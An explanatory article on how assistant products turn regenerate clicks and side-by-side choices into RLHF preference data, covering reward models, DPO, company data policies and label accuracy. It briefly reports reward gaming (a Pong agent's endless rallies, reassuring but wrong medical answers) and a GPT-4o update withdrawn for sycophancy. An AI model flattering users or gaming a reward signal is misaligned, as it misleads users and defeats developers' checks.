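# Regenerations and side-by-side choices as preference data for AI assistants

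## How a choice between two answers trains a model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn part of their behaviour from people's preferences between answers. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then adjusts it using many comparisons in which a person preferred one answer to another. This last stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

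Early systems took their comparisons from paid workers. Assistant products now produce similar data. Some show a user two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better (a side-by-side choice), and many let a user ask for another answer (a regeneration). A developer can record either event as a preference for one answer over the other. These records are cheap and plentiful, and they come from the people who use the assistant. But a click in the middle of someone's own task may not be the same kind of evidence as a paid worker's comparison.

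In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen that asked him to pick between two answers, nearly identical in content, from different test versions. The screen shows that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, collected such choices, but not what it did with them. Lambert writes that choices collected in a product may be used to train future models or only to evaluate them, depending on the application.

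### The record that a choice leaves

Suppose a user who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks an assistant about a headache. Two answers appear side by side, the user clicks the second, and the product stores this:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| prompt | I take lisinopril. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache? |
| chosen | Check with a pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, strain the kidneys. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice. |
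| rejected | Yes. Ibuprofen is a common painkiller and works well for headaches. Take it with food. |

A pairwise preference consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the documentation of a widely used training library, specifies these three fields. The library's two main trainers for preference data both accept such records, though one works best when each answer includes the prompt.

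The three fields omit details such as which answer was on the left, how long the user looked, and how strongly they preferred the winner. Some labelling projects do collect the strength of the preference. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced each rating to a win or loss before training.

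The chosen answer is also not necessarily correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a real record from a public dataset called PRISM, in which the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was the true one. However, Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong, or both right, and that a model can still learn from the difference.

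### Why comparisons, and who first made them

A developer could instead ask people to write the ideal answer or to score each answer out of ten. Writing is slow, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is seldom one correct text to copy. People also give scores inconsistently.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. They also tested both forms with computer-generated feedback, to separate the effect of the form from that of human inconsistency. Comparisons worked much better than scores for the robots, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games. The researchers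 taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. Raters could also declare a tie, which counted as half a win for each clip, or say that they could not compare the two, in which case the pair was left out of the data. A record that stores only a chosen and a rejected answer cannot represent either of these responses.

OpenAI applied the method to a general assistant in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers produced six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produced 36. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers,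 and the researchers acknowledged that a contractor who had only the prompt to go on might misjudge what the customer wanted.

OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in nearly the same way. It took conversations that its trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had the trainers rank them (OpenAI, 2022). For both systems, the sources show that paid workers made the comparisons used to train the model.

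### From choices to scores

A training algorithm needs a number to increase, and a pile of wins and losses does not supply one directly. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

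If A scores 1 more than B, A should win 73% of the time, because exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two players' points predicts who wins.

A single click doesn't show how strongly a user preferred an answer. The estimated gap between scores reflects strength only through how often users choose one answer over the other, so if they split nearly evenly over similar pairs, the gap is small. The formula uses only this gap, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100. Pairwise data therefore can't show whether both answers to a prompt were good or both were bad.

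Prompts rarely repeat, so nobody can simply count wins for each answer. Instead the developer trains a reward model, usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the chosen answer (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser). For each record, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

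Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as above. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. The correction to the score gap is also larger when the model gave the choice a lower probability, with a gradient of size 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Records that contradict the current scores therefore produce the largest corrections, even when the person clicked the wrong answer by accident, so some versions of the loss allow for wrong labels.

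Developers can check the scores by comparing the win rates that the formula predicts from them with people's actual choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, made this comparison. The match was very close for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons. For models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, people chose the higher-scoring answer slightly more often than predicted. InstructGPT's reward models gave the higher score to the answer that labellers preferred about 72% of the time, and about 70% of the time for labellers whose choices were not in the training data. Labellers agreed with one another at a similar rate.

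Predictions can be well calibrated on average even when no hidden scores exist. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that, in this case, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed choice rates. If answer A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce these rates. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, even though users clearly prefer one answer in each.

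### From scores to a trained assistant

Once the reward model exists, the assistant can practise against it without any further human choices. In InstructGPT the procedure ran as follows:

1. The assistant receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The reward model scores the answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts a penalty, which grows as the assistant's word probabilities drift from those of the model it started as.
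4. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the assistant's parameters so that answers with a high net score become more likely.
5. The loop moves on to the next prompt, from a set of about 31,000.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is only reliable on text that resembles what people compared. Far from that text, the assistant can find answers that score well but are no better. Christiano and colleagues saw a version of this in the video game Pong when they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. The player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons of the player's behaviour as it improved prevented this. For the same reason, Lambert recommends comparing answers from the current family of models, which a live product does almost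 automatically.

None of these five steps checks an answer against the facts. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it listed the lack of a "source of truth" during reinforcement learning among the reasons the system sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. If people preferred the reassuring answer about ibuprofen often enough, the reward model would score reassuring answers highly, and the assistant would learn to give them.

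### Training without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. It starts from a known result about the goal in the loop above. The assistant that best balances score against penalty gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the answer's score, and β sets how heavily the penalty weighs.

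Solving that equation for r gives the score in terms of the assistant itself. An answer's score equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained assistant is to write it than the starting model was, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to one prompt, the extra term cancels. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

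loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

- x, y_w and y_l are the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, as before.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant in training writes answer y to prompt x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, which stays frozen.
- β is the weight of the penalty, and σ is the logistic curve.

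With β at 0.1, a score gap of 1 means that the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so over a 200-token answer this comes to a change of about 5% per token. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly when the rejected answer currently has the higher score. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarising and at single-turn dialogue.

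Both routes remain in use. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are trained with DPO and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Most of OLMo 3's preference pairs did not come from human choices. A rule of thumb supplied 125,000 of them, and another 125,000 came from GPT-4.1 used as a judge. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses an existing reward model and reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so that the score applies to the assistant's own new answers instead of a fixed set of pairs. Likewise, with user choices, DPO would train on the two texts the user saw, while a reward model would apply what it learned from the user's choice to texts that no user has seen.

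### What the method assumes about each pair

Both losses treat y_w as better than y_l. A click shows this only if the user read both answers, the choice reflects their quality, the person choosing represents the assistant's users, and the two answers differed only in content. All four conditions are hard to meet in product data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) finds that paid annotation relies on similar assumptions: that people have a preference, that the task captures it, and that averaging over their disagreements recovers the truth. The paper considers these assumptions reasonable when one answer is clearly better and doubtful when the question depends on values.

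The losses compare the scores of two answers, so the user needs to have read both. If the user with the headache had read only the first answer, found it good enough and clicked, training on that click would still have lowered the second answer's score. Dataset descriptions tend to assume that people read both answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* covers 128,287 comparisons from an arena, a public site where visitors judge answers from two unnamed models, and presents each as a preference formed after reading both replies. Paid labellers are expected to read both, but a user with a headache wants one answer and may not read the second.

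Quality is even harder to judge. The user asked about ibuprofen because they did not know whether it was safe. They can tell which answer is clearer or more reassuring, but little on the screen helps them tell which is right. InstructGPT's contractors had written instructions that required them to consider truthfulness, whereas users of a product are only asked which answer they prefer.

Choices collected in a product seem to represent users better than labellers' choices do, because users make them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT followed the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers often don't state their reasons for design choices such as whom to hire. But only some users of a product respond, and the loss adds up their choices as though one person had made them all. Someone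 who clicks a hundred times therefore counts a hundred times as much as someone who clicks once, unless the developer sets a cap.

The notation reflects the last assumption, because the score r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the text. It has no term for which answer appeared on the left or which finished loading first, so any effect these had on the click ends up in the text's score. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* counts the interface among the many things that a reward model combines into a single score. A labelling project can keep the display the same for every worker, but a product runs on phones and desktops, changes its design from month to month, and delivers some answers faster than others.

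## What assistant products record and what they say they do with it

How much a developer can learn from a user's choice depends on the interface that collected it. Assistant products may occasionally show two answers and let the user choose, ask a question after the user regenerates an answer, record a regeneration without asking anything, offer several drafts at once, or run an arena. These interfaces differ in what the product logs, whether the user can decline to choose or call a tie, and whether the same model wrote all the answers.

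### Two answers on one screen

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers with the line "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." A user quoted this line in a complaint on OpenAI's forum titled *Stupid Feature*. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, reproduces a similar screen from May 2024. The two answers can come from different versions of the assistant, as they did on the screen Lambert saw.

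Users give different accounts of whether they can decline to choose between two answers. In *Stupid Feature*, a user wrote that ChatGPT forced them to pick one of two bad answers, which suggests that their screen had no option for a tie. Another user, in *[Topic] A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, reported skipping both answers when short of time, or picking one at random. Despite that title, a side-by-side choice is not an A/B test, because in an A/B test each user sees only one version and the developer compares group averages.

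Google documents its equivalent in more detail. Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out the company's models, occasionally shows two answers to a prompt and asks for a vote, a feature that Google calls Inline Preference Voting. According to Google's *Feedback*, the policy for the site, the company records:

- the prompt, the conversation so far and any uploaded files
- all the answers shown
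- the user's vote and any written comments
- parameter settings and technical details, such as which model wrote an answer.

This record contains much more than the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The list does not include the position of each answer or the time the user took, although "system metadata" could cover either. Voting is voluntary. The policy does not mention ties or whether the two answers come from one model or two, but Google can work out the number of models from its logs. Google says the votes help it understand which outputs users find most helpful, a purpose that fits both evaluation and training.

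What a developer can learn from a side-by-side choice depends on which model wrote each answer. If one model wrote both answers about ibuprofen, the user's click records a preference between two samples from that model and gives no reason to launch one version over another. If the current model wrote one and a candidate replacement wrote the other, the click also counts as a win or a loss for the candidate. If the candidate wins 5,400 of 10,000 such choices, its win rate is 54%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point if the choices are independent, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer could launch the candidate on this evidence, train a reward model on the same 10,000 records, or do both, and the user's screen would look the same in each case.

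### Asking for another answer

In May 2023, when a user regenerated an answer, ChatGPT asked whether the new one was better, worse or the same, so the user could report a tie. In *Extend*, a forum request for an extra option to cover server errors, a user quoted a shorter wording, "Was this response better or worse?"

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users that month. About 63% had given feedback after a regeneration at some point, compared with 76% who had used the thumbs buttons and 29% who had written comments. Of those who had given feedback after a regeneration, 47% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are probably too high for users in general, because the researchers recruited partly on AI forums and partly through a screening survey that asked about feedback. They also relied on people's memories because they had no access to OpenAI's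 logs.

A product can also generate another answer without asking the user anything. ChatGPT's menu for changing an answer offers "Try again", "Add details", "More concise", "Search the web" and "Think longer", according to AI Design Patterns' *Response Refinement*. Only "Try again" is a regeneration in the strict sense, because the other options add an instruction to the prompt.

The user may not be able to compare the old answer with the new one. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, on OpenAI's forum, ZhurinovBeket complained that the previous answer disappeared after a regeneration. OpenAI's support team replied that "Try again" now replaces the answer instead of keeping several versions in view. Other users still saw arrows for moving between versions, at least sometimes. A reply to j_dub in *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT* said the arrows were available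 on desktop but not in the mobile app, and *Urgent regression* (2026) describes arrows that appeared after a regeneration and could vanish when the page reloaded.

OpenAI's servers appear to keep earlier answers even when the arrows for viewing them are gone. In *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, a user inspected the data that ChatGPT sent to their browser and found every message, the branches of the conversation, and a link from each message to the one before it. *ChatGPT Export Format*, the documentation of an independent conversion tool, describes a similar structure in the files that users can download, along with records of their feedback. When a user regenerates an answer and isn't asked to compare the two versions, the data can therefore contain two answers to one prompt without a stated preference between them. The user also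 has no way to mark a tie or decline to compare them.

The same model usually, but not always, writes both answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 describe a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, that takes over when a paying user reaches the usage limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If a user asked for another answer just after reaching that limit, the smaller model would write it.

Regenerations are attractive as data because they are common. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI companions and fictional characters, reported more than 70 million model responses a day. Users regenerated about 20% of them and rated about 1%, which comes to about 14 million regenerations and 700,000 ratings a day. Chai recorded whether the user had regenerated each response.

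### Several drafts, and arenas

Image generators such as Midjourney offer several images for each prompt, normally by running a single model several times, and the user picks one to keep or develop. Users make this choice as part of their work, so the product does not need to ask them separately which image they prefer. If there are four images, one pick gives three pairwise preferences, for the chosen image over each of the others, but does not rank the other three. A user who likes none of them does not have to pick. Lambert writes that these companies fine-tune their models on the selections. He is less clear about whether choices on ChatGPT's two-answer screen are used for training.

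In an arena, a visitor enters a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes. The best-known site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, whose early interface also let visitors declare a tie. The answers come from different models because the votes are used to rank models. The ranking uses the same idea as the Bradley–Terry model, but scores each model instead of each answer. Arena votes are therefore primarily evaluation data, although anyone who has the texts and votes can also train on them.

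People visit an arena to compare models, but in a product the comparison interrupts whatever else they came to do. Google AI Studio combines the two settings. Its Build Arena lets users compare apps that models wrote for them, and Google records the instructions, the generated code, the resulting app and the vote. Google describes these votes as part of "comparative model evaluations", but this does not rule out training on them, because the policy that covers them also allows the company to use feedback to develop its machine-learning technologies.

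### What the policies allow

OpenAI trains its models on conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out gives feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A choice between responses on a screen with the words "help make ChatGPT better" would seem to be feedback too, but OpenAI does not say so explicitly. It is less clear whether a regeneration counts as feedback when ChatGPT asks no question about it. A version of the page that OpenAI dated 13 March 2026 has the same default and opt-out but does not include the exception for feedback from individual users.

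OpenAI does not train on temporary chats. By default, it also does not train on data from business accounts or from developers who use its models through the API. Those developers can choose to share data, for example by giving feedback on OpenAI's testing site.

Google has a similar exception for Gemini, its main consumer assistant. If users turn off a setting named Keep activity, Google does not use their future chats to improve its AI models unless they submit feedback. That feedback can share more than the conversation it concerns. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, the company collects it with context that includes the last 24 hours of the user's chats, along with the uploads and connected-app data in those chats. Trained teams review this material, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

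The notice also lists "interaction logs" among the data that Google collects as people use Gemini. Google doesn't mention regenerations specifically, but the category is broad enough to include a click to request another answer. The notice allows Google to use this data for its generative models.

Anthropic applies a comparable rule to Claude's commercial products. By default, it does not train on their inputs or outputs. But according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone presses thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may use it for training, research or analysis. It first removes the link to the user's and customer's identifiers. The owner of a team or enterprise account can switch the rating buttons off. The rule covers ratings of single answers, and the page does not mention side-by-side choices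 or regenerations.

These policies permit companies to train on conversations but don't confirm that they have. Even a company that trains on a conversation may not learn from the user's judgement of the responses. It can train a model to imitate the text, or give the prompt to paid workers and train on their judgements. For example, Google's reviewers assess a subset of Gemini chats and suggest better responses, and Google improves its models using these suggestions, which reflect the reviewers' preferences rather than the user's.

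### Choosing a model, training a reward model, training the assistant

A developer can use people's choices to decide which model to launch, to train a reward model, or to train the assistant itself. Choosing between two finished models changes neither of them. Training a reward model changes only the scores, which reach users when the developer trains the assistant with them or uses them to pick among its answers. For four products, companies have documented the following:

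| Product | Choosing what to launch | Training a reward model | Training the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Users' preferences in experiments | Answers that users flagged as false | Conversations; thumbs ratings in one GPT-4o update |
| Meta AI | Predicted Love reactions, as a proposed check | Love reactions | Love reactions, in test versions |
| Meta's AI characters | Engagement in A/B tests | Thumbs-up reactions and continued chats, among other signals | Answers selected with the help of those two signals |
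| Chai | Conversation length and retention in A/B tests | Regenerations and ended conversations | None; the reward model picks among answers |

The policies for Gemini, Google AI Studio and Claude permit such uses in general terms, but they do not show in which of these ways the companies have used users' choices.

In August 2024, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, to a version that users tended to prefer, according to the company's experiments and qualitative feedback. In January 2026, it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time after observing that users preferred faster responses. OpenAI does not say whether this evidence came from side-by-side choices or A/B tests. Either way, preferences influenced what its users received. They also influence what xAI's users receive, through live comparisons between versions of its assistant, Grok.

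There is also evidence of training on user feedback, but not on side-by-side choices. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used answers ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, along with comparisons from labellers, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings in training the GPT-4o update it withdrew for sycophancy in April 2025. The promise on the two-answer screen would be true if OpenAI trained on the choices, but also if it used them only to decide which version to launch.

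**Meta AI.** Meta has published the most complete account of training a general assistant on user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the Love reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one. The researchers built a dataset of a million answers, raised the share with a Love reaction to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive one. Each record covered a single answer rather than a chosen and rejected pair.

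They used this reward model to evaluate versions of the assistant and to train new ones. To test it as an evaluator, they scored ten earlier versions on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the Love reaction rates from live tests of those versions, and the researchers proposed using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less. They then trained two versions of the assistant with the Love score added to rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with real users, the version with a small weight on Love received 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline, and the version with three times that weight received 28% more than the baseline. The paper does not establish that Meta launched either version for everyone.

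**Meta's AI characters** are personas that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind them. The main reward model learned from trained annotators' pairwise preferences. The developers gave user signals a smaller role because these signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

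They tried five such signals: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, a love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. They dropped all but continuation and thumbs-up, which they used only to select training examples. In this kind of selection, a model writes several answers to a real user's prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developers keep the best one if its score passes a threshold. The next version of the assistant then trains on the kept answers.

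The team judged new versions with A/B tests, which did not require users to compare two answers. It typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, and compared them over a week. "Breadth" measured how regularly users engaged at all, and "depth" measured the amount of engagement among those who did. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch improved on the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

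Nie and colleagues list regenerating a response among the user behaviours in production that indicate the user's experience. It is not one of the five signals they tested, and they don't explain why.

Chai is the only company here that says outright that it trains on regenerate clicks. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) labels a response as bad if the user regenerated it and as acceptable otherwise. The researchers trained reward models on these labels, on whether the conversation continued, and on star ratings. According to Chai Research, combining regenerations and ended conversations worked best.

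In these experiments, the chatbot wrote several candidate answers, the reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. In A/B tests, this selection made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of new users still active after a month by more than 30%. The clicks did not change the chatbot's parameters in these experiments, and Irvine and colleagues described training the chatbot as a later step.

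Chai aimed to entertain, so its results do not show that regenerations would be a useful signal for an assistant that answers medical or legal questions. These accounts also do not show that any major general-purpose assistant trains on regenerations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not mention regenerate clicks in their data-use policies, and Meta mentions them only for its characters, without reporting that it trained on them. However, the permissions that OpenAI and Google reserve are broad enough that either company could train on regenerations without changing its policy.

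## From a regenerate click to a preference pair

To turn a regeneration into a pairwise preference, a developer must determine which of the two answers the user preferred. If the product prompts the user to rate the new answer as better, worse or the same, the developer can use that rating, which researchers call explicit feedback. Otherwise, the developer has to infer the preference from what the user did, which researchers call implicit feedback.

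### What the user does after the click

Suppose the user who takes lisinopril regenerates the answer about ibuprofen. The events run in this order:

1. The assistant answers that ibuprofen works well for headaches.
2. The user clicks "Try again".
3. The assistant writes a new answer to the same prompt, usually with the same model.
4. The user keeps the new answer, regenerates again, returns to the old answer or leaves.

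The simplest rule treats a regenerate click as a rejection of the old answer and labels the new one as preferred, even though the user clicked before the new answer existed. The click can reflect the user's opinion of the old answer, but not a comparison of the two. Only the user's next action gives any evidence about the new answer.

| Next action | Label it suggests | Where the label fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
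| Keeps the new answer and carries on | New beats old | The user settles for it, or can no longer see the old one |
| Regenerates again | The answer finally kept beats all the earlier ones, which stay unranked among themselves | The user is collecting versions and likes several |
| Returns to the old answer and carries on from there | Old beats new | The user only wanted to copy a passage from it |
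| Leaves | None | The user may have what they needed or may have given up |

A user's reply is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it seems, because users also reply to correct the assistant. "Thanks, how many can I take?" and "No, I told you I take lisinopril" would both count as continuing the conversation under Meta's definition for its AI characters, which is a reply within ten minutes.

A return to the old answer is the best evidence of the four, because the user has seen both answers and made some effort to choose one. It is only possible if the interface keeps the old answer. Where "Try again" replaces it, the new answer is recorded as the winner in every silent pair. OpenAI's support team suggested that ZhurinovBeket type "regenerate" as a message instead, which keeps both answers visible. But the log then contains an ordinary message, and the old answer is in the model's context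 when it writes the new one, so the two answers are no longer independent attempts.

Leaving is the hardest action to interpret, because both satisfied and frustrated users do it. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that in students' conversations with ChatGPT, short thank-you messages often came at the end of a successful exchange, while expressions of frustration were among the strongest predictors that a student would stop. A user who leaves right after a regenerated answer writes no last message to show whether they were satisfied or frustrated.

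### Why people click

Labeling the new answer as preferred assumes that the user clicked regenerate because the old answer was bad. Users also click for several other reasons, and those clicks produce the same record.

**The answer failed.** OpenAI's *Troubleshooting ChatGPT error messages* advises users to click "Regenerate" when ChatGPT reports an error generating a response. At one time, ChatGPT asked some users who did this to compare the new answer with the error message. *Extend* comes from a user who regenerated regularly because of server problems and could not answer the question because they had never seen an original response. In *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, Ibrahim described the same problem and asked for a button to report that the first reply had an error. In *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, a software developer pointed out that "better"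 could refer to the content or to the response time. After a network failure there is no original content to compare, so the question pushes people towards judging speed.

These posts show that ChatGPT collected such judgements, but they don't show that OpenAI trained on them. If a developer did train on them, the harm would depend on what the log recorded. If the rejected text was an error message, a reward model would learn that any answer is better than an error, which is true but useless. If the connection failed only on the user's side, the server might have a complete original answer that the user never saw, and training would lower its score for no reason. Training could also wrongly penalize an answer that stopped halfway, because the user may have liked the part that arrived.

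**The user wants variety.** ZhurinovBeket regenerated answers to get several variants for work and choose among them. Someone who asks for a slogan might regenerate nine times and use the third version. A rule that treats the last answer as better than the earlier ones would wrongly rank the slogan they used below the last one.

**The user is curious or is checking the first answer.** The user with the headache might regenerate to see whether the assistant gives the same advice twice. If it does, the user may trust both answers more and have no preference between them.

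**The assistant refused.** In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), statements by ChatGPT about its own limitations made up about 7% of the annotated turns. One student asked why they were qualified for a job and was told that an AI has no qualifications, then reworded the question and got a usable outline. Another student typed an insult and left after ChatGPT declined a request because it could not see the images. Regenerating takes less effort than rewording. If the new answer complies, training on the pair makes the model less likely to refuse, which is the right lesson from the job question but the wrong one when the assistant ought to refuse.

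**The user changed the request.** Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* counts "More Concise" as a way to regenerate a response. A log that also counted it as a regeneration would record a request for a shorter answer as a rejection, and would store the shorter text as the better answer to the original prompt, which didn't include that request.

### How often the label would be right

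A calculation with assumed figures shows how much these motives matter. Suppose one model writes both answers as independent random draws, and no two answers are equal in quality. The developer labels every regeneration "new beats old".

For users who regenerate only when the old answer falls in the worst quarter of what the model writes, the new answer has a 75% chance of falling outside that quarter, where it is always better. Otherwise, both answers are in the worst quarter, and the new one has an even chance of being better. The label is therefore right 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5% of the time.

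When users click regenerate for reasons unrelated to quality, the old and new answers are equally likely to be better, so the label is right 50% of the time. If 60% of clicks come from dissatisfied users, whose labels are right 87.5% of the time, and 40% come from the rest, the overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 72.5%.

In general, if a share p of clicks comes from dissatisfaction, and dissatisfied users reject the worst share t of answers, then:

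accuracy = 1/2 + p(1 − t)/2

| Share of clicks due to dissatisfaction | Users reject the worst 10% | Worst 25% | Worst 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 63.5% | 61.3% | 57.5% |
| 60% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 83.8% | 72.5% |

The 72.5% figure and the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's contractors measure different things. If each contractor independently picked the better answer with the same probability, 73% agreement would imply that each was right about 84% of the time. Two independent sets of labels that were each right 72.5% of the time would agree on only about 60% of pairs.

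Silent clicks with this accuracy are still informative, and a popular product collects many of them. The 40% of clicks unrelated to quality do less harm than one might expect. Because both answers come from the same model, the winners in those pairs do not differ systematically from the losers. The pairs therefore mostly dilute the signal and shrink the score gaps that training estimates.

That protection disappears when the old and new answers differ in some consistent way. Error messages, cut-off texts, the "More Concise" option and a switch of model all create such differences. If a smaller model takes over when a user reaches a limit, training on the label "new beats old" will repeatedly reward the smaller model's style. Developers should remove these cases before training. They usually can, because the server records whether an answer finished, which option the user chose and which model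 wrote each text.

The server logs don't show how many of the remaining clicks came from dissatisfaction. To find out, developers can ask a random sample of users, after they regenerate, whether the new answer was better, worse or the same. The share who say "better", leaving out ties, estimates the accuracy of the silent label, although always seeing the new answer second may affect users' replies. Even if the share is close to half, the clicks may still be useful for comparing two model versions in an A/B test. Curious users should click about equally often in both groups, so a difference in regeneration rates would mostly reflect dissatisfaction or failures.

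### The same inference in web search

Search engines had this problem two decades ago. A person who searches, finds nothing useful and tries different words leaves a record of rejected results and later ones. Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, called such a sequence a query chain and used it to infer which pages people preferred. For example, someone on Cornell's library site searched for "NDLF", hoping to find the National Digital Library Foundation, and got only meeting notes. If the person finds the right page with a later query, the search engine can learn to show that page for "NDLF" too.

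The researchers based their rules on an eye-tracking study of 36 students using Google. The students usually read results from the top down, looked at the first two, and looked at one result below any they clicked. The rules therefore could not count a result as rejected if the user probably never saw it.

The researchers then tested the rules on 16 more students. Five judges saw the pages these students had encountered, in random order and without Google's summaries, and ranked them. The researchers checked how often the inferred preferences matched the judges' rankings.

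| Rule | Agreement with judges |
| --- | --- |
| A clicked result beats the unclicked results above it | 78.2% |
| A clicked top result beats an unclicked second result | 63.4% |
| A result clicked after a new query beats results skipped in the earlier query, where the user had clicked something | 68.0% |
| A result clicked after a new query beats the top two results of an earlier query in which the user clicked nothing | 84.5% |
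| Two judges, compared with each other | 86.4% |

The rule's 84.5% accuracy almost matched the judges' rate of agreement with one another. To see why, the researchers applied a similar rule to chains in which the user had clicked a result from the earlier query, and accuracy fell to 67.7%. The strong evidence came from the combination of clicking nothing in the earlier results and then clicking something in the later ones.

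A regenerate click supplies at most half of that combination. The equivalent in an assistant would be a user who neither copied from the old answer nor replied to it, regenerated, and then copied from the new answer or built on it. The comparison also favours search because people who search again usually choose better words and so have reason to expect better results, whereas someone who regenerates gets another draw from the same model. But regenerating keeps the prompt the same, so both answers respond to the same request.

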